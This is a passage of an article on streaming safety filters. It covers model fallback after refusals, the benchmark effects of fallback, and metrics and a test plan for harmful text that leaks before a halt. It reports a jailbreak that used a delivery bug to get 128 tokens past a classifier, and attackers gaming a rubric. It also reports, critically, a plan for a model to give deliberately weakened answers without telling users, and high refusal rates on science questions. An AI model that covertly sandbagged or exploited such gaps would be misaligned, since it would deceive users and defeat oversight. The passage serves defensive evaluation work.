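After a refusal, Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation before continuing with the same model. Otherwise, the filter checks the refused text again on the next turn and the refusals continue. The developer can remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the whole history. Anthropic's sample code clears everything, which is simple, but a user who triggers the filter after an hour's work loses all of that context.

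Removing the latest message doesn't always prevent another refusal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the filter in Anthropic's own apps checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. If a web page caused the refusal, the user can rewrite the question repeatedly and still trigger the filter. An application that keeps track of what it added to each request is more likely to find the cause.

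The alternative is to leave the history alone and stay with the fallback model. With server-side fallback, Anthropic's API stores which model took over a conversation for about an hour and sends later requests straight to it. This avoids a new refusal on every turn, but the routing isn't guaranteed, so the application must still handle refusals from the original model. One false positive can also leave the user with a weaker model for the rest of the conversation, even for questions unrelated to the flagged one.

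### Tool calls, reasoning and agents

People can usually still read a chat answer that was halted partway, but software may not be able to read a halted tool call. Models call outside tools by writing structured data, such as a file name and the text to save in that file. If the filter stops the model partway through, the data has no closing bracket and software can't parse it. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to drop the truncated call.

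Anthropic's rule for server-side fallback goes further. When the application sends the turn back, it must drop any call to the customer's own tools from before the switch, even a complete one. This is dangerous if the application has already acted on the call. For example, if it sent an email as soon as the call arrived and the filter then fired, the fallback model has no record of the email and may send it again. The application can avoid this by waiting for the response to end before running any tool.

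Reasoning blocks contain the first model's working before its answer, in a form that many other models can't read. After a fallback partway through a response, the developer must drop the reasoning blocks from before the switch, but keep the text and leave the marker exactly where it was. A manual retry that claims the fallback credit must instead match the refused request exactly, including any reasoning from earlier turns, and the API then handles the old blocks itself.

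Agents complicate this further because a single task can involve many model calls. If a main agent has several subagents and the filter stops one, only that subagent moves to the fallback model. A plan written by the stronger model may then depend on work by the weaker one. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to calls that a tool makes, so each of those calls needs its own setting.

Software often builds a retry separately from the original request, so developers can easily forget to include a fallback model in the retry, even though retries are the requests most likely to need one. The fallback model also needs spare capacity. If it is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal and names a model to try directly.

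Ordinary monitoring won't reveal most of these failures. A refusal returns status code 200, the same as a successful request, and Anthropic marks refused items in batch jobs as "succeeded". If a stream switches models partway through, the model name sent at the start is still that of the original model. Anthropic recommends logging every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, then setting an alert for the gap between the two counts. The usage record lists each attempt, including those on later turns that go straight to the fallback model without a marker.

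### From silent to visible handling

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with one safeguard that users couldn't see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, according to the model's safety document, Fable would give deliberately weakened answers to requests connected with developing advanced language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Cybersecurity and biology requests already produced a visible notice and a switch to a weaker model.

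After a day of criticism from researchers, Anthropic reversed the policy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes the company's statement that flagged requests "will visibly fall back to Opus 4.8" and that the API would return a reason. The change covered only this one category, and Anthropic's documentation reflects it. The guide that Bricken and colleagues published on launch day lists no category for language-model development, while the November version includes "frontier_llm".

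*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for keeping the safeguard secret, which is that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. This reasoning has some merit, because every visible halt gives an attacker information about where the limit is. But a researcher who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened may blame the research idea, publish a wrong result or spend days looking for a bug. With a visible halt, the researcher can at least use another model.

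Anthropic's apps now show a notice when the model changes and label the answer with the model that wrote it. If users turn automatic switching off, the conversation pauses and they choose whether to edit the message or send it to a weaker model. If automatic switching is on, the model picker stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. The filter may then fire again if the flagged request is still in the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

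### Fallback and benchmark scores

Independent testers of Fable 5 had to decide whether to count fallback answers from Opus 4.8 as Fable's. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected the results. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, counted the fallback answers as Fable's. They occurred on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Fable came first with 64.9, 3.5% above Opus 4.8.

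Vals AI, another testing company, published scores under both rules, including for GPQA Diamond, a set drawn from the GPQA science questions.

| Test | Opus answers included | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

The overall score barely changed because few of its tasks triggered the filter. On GPQA Diamond, the 37.6-point gap comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. The 93.18% score is a fair measure of what a customer with fallback gets, but a poor measure of Fable's own knowledge of science. The 55.56% score doesn't measure that knowledge either, because Fable might have been able to answer the questions it refused.

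Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, comes closer to measuring a handover partway through the work. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When Opus did some or all of the work, the pass rate was 17.6%, but those tasks may have been harder, so the drop from 22.8% doesn't isolate the effect of changing models.

The published figures for this test also don't quite fit together. The testers reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, which would give a combined pass rate of 21.0%:

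0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0

The reported rate is 22.0%, which implies that fallback affected only about 15% of tasks. The 35% may count refusals in a different way.

The filter usually stopped a flagged question before Fable wrote anything, so most of these results reflect prompt filtering rather than halts partway through an answer. They also describe the filter as it was in June. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 6 August, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* links to an announcement of changes that substantially reduce false positives in biology. Repeating the GPQA test could therefore give a very different score even if Fable hadn't changed.

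## Measuring how much harmful text gets out before the halt

The usual score for a safety filter is the share of harmful responses it flags. This is a fair measure when the filter checks each response before showing it, because a flagged response never reaches the user. In a stream, a flag at the first harmful word counts the same as a flag at the end, although by then the user may have read the whole response.

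### Two filters with the same score

Suppose two filters each flag 95 of 100 harmful responses. Every response is 800 tokens long and appears on screen as it is generated. The first filter fires after 40 tokens and the second after 600. A grader then scores only the visible text, giving one point for each of 12 listed harmful details it contains. An attack succeeds if the score is at least 6. Sharma and colleagues set their threshold for a successful attack in a similar way, at half the average score of a model without safety training. In this example, that average would be 12.

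If the responses give the details at an even rate, one appears about every 67 tokens.

| | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Visible text at the flag | 40 tokens | 600 tokens |
| Score of the visible text | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Successful attacks, including the 5 missed | 5 | 100 |

The second filter fails every time. To keep its flagged responses below the pass mark, the operator would have to hold back more than 200 tokens, which take over three seconds to generate.

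Whether a filter succeeds depends on where the harmful details are in the response. If the first 500 tokens are harmless background and all 12 details are in the last 300, the second filter succeeds because it lets out only 4 of them. But when a response opens with a summary of the crucial quantities, even 40 tokens may be too many. Someone therefore has to grade the released text, because the position of the halt isn't enough to show whether the filter succeeded.

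Published results contain real examples of the same problem. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained a trial version of their ToRA filter without estimates of where the harm begins. With 5% false alarms allowed, it caught 85.0% of harmful responses, slightly more than the finished version's 83.6%, but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5. Anyone choosing by the share flagged would have picked the slower filter. (The trial was a single training run.)

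Kavumba and colleagues tested a StreamGuard variant that learned from the least harmful continuation of each prefix. It caught about 91% of harmful responses, close to the 92% for the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream. But the variant fired after the end of the harmful sentence in 9.0% of all responses, compared with 2.2% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

The gap can look even larger for a general-purpose model. On the StreamSafe test set, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 95.8 on complete responses but flagged only 31% of the harmful ones within their first two sentences. Some of those delays may have been correct, because a response can turn harmful after its second sentence.

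### When a flag at any point counts as a success

In their January 2026 test on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate.

The published success rate can understate the real one but can't overstate it. Suppose 1,000 responses are harmful when complete, and the classifier never flags 14 of them. The published rate would be 1.4%, about what the paper's best probe achieved. If another 50 responses already count as harmful under the rubric before the flag arrives, the real rate for a user who sees text immediately is 6.4%. A second classifier that misses 20 responses but always flags the rest early enough would have a published and real rate of 2.0%. It would rank below the first classifier on the published rate and above it on the real rate.

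This caveat applies to the test on recorded exchanges. When people attack a running system and submit the text they received, the grader sees only what got out. This kind of test also covers the software that delivers the text, which was at fault in one case.

### The 128-token error

In the bug bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran on their prototype, the one apparent universal jailbreak relied on a delivery error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the harmful content.

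An extra 128 tokens is roughly 80 to 100 words, or about two seconds of output at 60 tokens a second. In the 800-token example, it would be worth only about two rubric points. A dense answer can contain much more harmful detail in the same space. A participant working through all ten test questions could collect up to 1,280 extra tokens.

The fault would not have appeared in a log of the classifier's verdicts, because the classifier had fired. Retraining the classifier or lowering its threshold would not have fixed it. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers need to test the deployment infrastructure as well as the classifiers. For an operator, this means recording what reaches the user, because a filter can fire on time and still fail if, for example, the delivery program keeps sending queued text after the halt.

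### Four measures

Suppose the guide for poachers begins at token 201, the filter fires at token 221, and the last token to reach the user is token 230. An operator should report four things:

- **Detection delay** is the position where the filter fires minus the position of the first harmful token, or 221 − 201 = 20 tokens. A negative delay means that the filter fired before any harm appeared.
- **Tokens exposed** is the amount of text delivered from the first harmful token onwards. Here it is 30 tokens. If the operator had held back enough text, it would be zero with the same detection delay.
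- **Harm in the visible prefix** is the rubric score of everything the user received. It shows whether those 30 tokens contain a usable instruction or only a heading.
- **Per-response false-positive rate** is the share of harmless responses that the filter halts at any point.

The number of tokens exposed depends on the classifier's detection delay, the chunk size, the time each check takes and any delivery errors. If more tokens are exposed than the detection delay and known waiting times can explain, the operator should look for a fault in the delivery software.

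Median detection delay usually leaves out missed responses because they have no delay, but their exposure is all the harmful text they contain. Suppose each harmful response contains 300 harmful tokens. One filter catches half the responses and lets out 5 harmful tokens before each halt, while another catches 90% and lets out 10. The first has the shorter median delay, but its average exposure across all harmful responses is about 153 tokens, compared with 39 for the second.

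The rubric can also overstate harm. Sharma and colleagues had a language model generate their rubric from the answers of a model without safety training. Their most successful attackers often exploited the grading by getting very long answers, which collected points through volume. The grader also sometimes had trouble distinguishing harmless knowledge from practical help. A late halt leaves more text to grade, so the same weakness could make the response seem more harmful than it was. Grading harmless answers of the same length on the same subject would show how many points textbook knowledge earns.

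The pass mark is partly a matter of choice. In their later automated tests, Sharma and colleagues required a response to cover only a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, with at least two distinct harmful ones. In the 800-token example, a quarter of the rubric is 3 points, which the visible text reaches after 200 tokens instead of 400. An operator should therefore keep the full distribution of scores as well as the number of passes.

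The other measures are easy to game unless the false-positive rate is reported with them, because a filter that halts every response at its first token exposes nothing. The timing of wrong halts also matters, since an early one withholds more harmless text than a late one. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) measures the share of harmless video frames that reach the viewer. The equivalent for text is the share of harmless tokens delivered, which distinguishes a wrong halt at token 10 of a 900-token answer from one at token 890.

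### What the published filters report

The table lists how developers have measured the timing of their filters.

| Filter | Timing measure | Counted from | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Share of the response read before the halt | Start of the response | FineHarm |
| SentGuard | Share flagged within a given number of sentences, and average first flagged sentence | Start of the response | StreamSafe and four public sets |
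| NExT-Guard | Position of the halt as a share of the response, compared with human marks | Start of the response | 300 responses |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Whether the first flag falls in the marked sentence | Marked sentence | 813 harmful responses |
| StreamGuard | On time, late or missed | End of the marked sentence | The same 813 |
| ToRA | Median delay in tokens | Start of the harm | The same 813 |

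These metrics count tokens, sentences or flags. They don't measure how harmful the visible text is, so a reader can't tell from them whether an attack on the complete system would have succeeded.

The percentage of a response read before the first flag is the hardest measure to interpret because it depends on the response's length. According to Yu and colleagues, SentGuard read 26.7% of the response before its first flag on BeaverTails and 4.7% on WildGuardTest. Judging by the number of tokens it saved on each set, it fired after roughly 23 tokens on BeaverTails and 22 on WildGuardTest. The percentages differ because the responses in WildGuardTest are longer.

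The 18% that Li and colleagues report for the Streaming Content Monitor has the same limitation. Their dataset labels every word, so they could use the same test to count the harmful words shown before each halt. Fang and colleagues could likewise use their human marks to calculate a delay for each response instead of comparing two distributions.

Counting from a marked sentence is better but still approximate. Kavumba and colleagues count from the end of the sentence because they consider its opening words usually neutral. This is reasonable for their purpose, but a filter can then count as "on time" even if it let out nearly a whole sentence of instructions.

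ToRA's figures are the easiest to compare because Zibakhsh and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate before measuring the delay. They note that part of the difference in delay may still come from the decision rules, since Qwen3Guard-Stream waits for two unsafe tokens in a row and ToRA waits for only one.

A bigger problem is that the harm in the shared test set nearly always begins in the first sentence, so a filter that reacts to the prompt alone can do very well. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, makes a related criticism of safety benchmarks that give each response a single label, because the label doesn't show when the harm begins. The report introduces SingStreamBench, which tests whether a filter doesn't fire during a harmless opening and then fires promptly when the harm begins. An operator needs both parts of that test, because a filter that fires too early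 gets a perfect exposure score.

### When a few tokens matter

Exposing a few tokens of a long procedure rarely matters. Thirty tokens of an 800-token guide might only name the equipment. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a process. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Fragments from repeated attempts can be combined, so an operator should also add up the exposed text for each account, much as Sharma and colleagues pooled all the reports from each participant.

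A password, a person's name or a slur can be only a few tokens long. With a median delay of 5 to 7 tokens, even a good streaming filter will often halt the response after the whole item is on the screen. Leaking part of a secret can also do harm, because a user who sees four digits of a six-digit code has only 100 possibilities left to try.

For items such as passwords, the operator should report the share of responses in which a complete item, or enough of one to be useful, reached the user. A 12-point rubric and average exposure are the wrong measures for this. An average exposure of two tokens could mean that one response in three gave away a six-token password. To lower the share, the operator can hold back enough text for the filter to recognise the whole item, or mask the item before delivery.

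### Tool calls

When a model calls a tool, the harm can happen before anyone reads the output. A command to delete a folder may be only 20 tokens long, and it takes effect when the software runs it. An assistant can also put a password into a web search, which sends the password to another company even if the chat window never displays it.

For tools, the equivalent of exposure is the number of harmful calls that ran before the filter reached a decision, and the effects of those calls. An email to the wrong person and a deleted database each count as one call, so the operator should list the effects as well as the number. The share of calls flagged is a poor measure of this exposure, because flagging a payment after it has gone through doesn't return the money.

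The safest arrangement is to hold every tool call until the filter has checked all of it, including the data it would send, even if ordinary text streams immediately. Software can't run half a call, so the only added wait is the check itself. Results from chatbots don't show how well a filter checks tool calls. Sharma and colleagues list testing only a chatbot with preset questions as one of the limitations of their evaluation.

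### A test plan

1. **Define failure before running anything.** For procedures, write a rubric and choose a pass mark. For secrets and slurs, decide how much of an item counts as a leak. For tools, list the calls that must never run. Set the permitted false-positive rate at the same time.

2. **Collect responses with the harm in different places.** Include some that are harmful from the first sentence and others that turn harmful after several hundred tokens. Pair the late ones with harmless responses that have the same opening. Have two people mark the first harmful sentence in each harmful response, and mark the exact token where they can agree on it.

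3. **Record complete responses without halting them.** Save the filter's score at every check. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* points out that a halted stream is exactly the beginning of the unhalted one, so a single recording can test every threshold. This doesn't work for filters that rewrite the text, or for later turns of a conversation, because a user who sees a halt will write something different.

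4. **Set the threshold on separate harmless responses, then measure false positives on new ones.** Use enough of them. In the video study, one wrong halt in 225 harmless streams gives a rate of 0.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08% to 2.47%. A test of that size can't distinguish a filter that meets a 1% limit from one that misses it by a factor of two.

5. **Calculate the detection delay and the misses.** Report early halts separately, so that they don't cancel out late ones in the average.

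6. **Test the delivery software with a dummy classifier.** Make it fire at a fixed position, such as token 100, while the model writes harmless text. Record what reaches the user's device and compare the last token with the expected one. Repeat this under heavy load, after a dropped connection, and in every app that shows the model's output. This test needs no harmful text, and it could have caught an error like the one in the bug bounty.

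7. **Run the real filter through the same delivery path.** Count the exposed tokens in what the user's device received, including text that the app later removed. Grade that text against the rubric and check it for complete secrets. Include the responses that the filter missed.

8. **Test the tools in a sandbox.** Replace real email, payment and file systems with copies that log each call and the time it ran. Compare those times with the times of the filter's verdicts.

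9. **Pay people to attack the whole system.** Grade only what they received, both for each response and for each account. Investigate every apparent success to find out whether the classifier or the delivery software failed, because the two need different repairs.

10. **Repeat the relevant steps after each change.** A new guarded model or classifier calls for the whole plan. A change to the app or the network software may leave the classifier's scores untouched, but it still requires steps 6 to 8.
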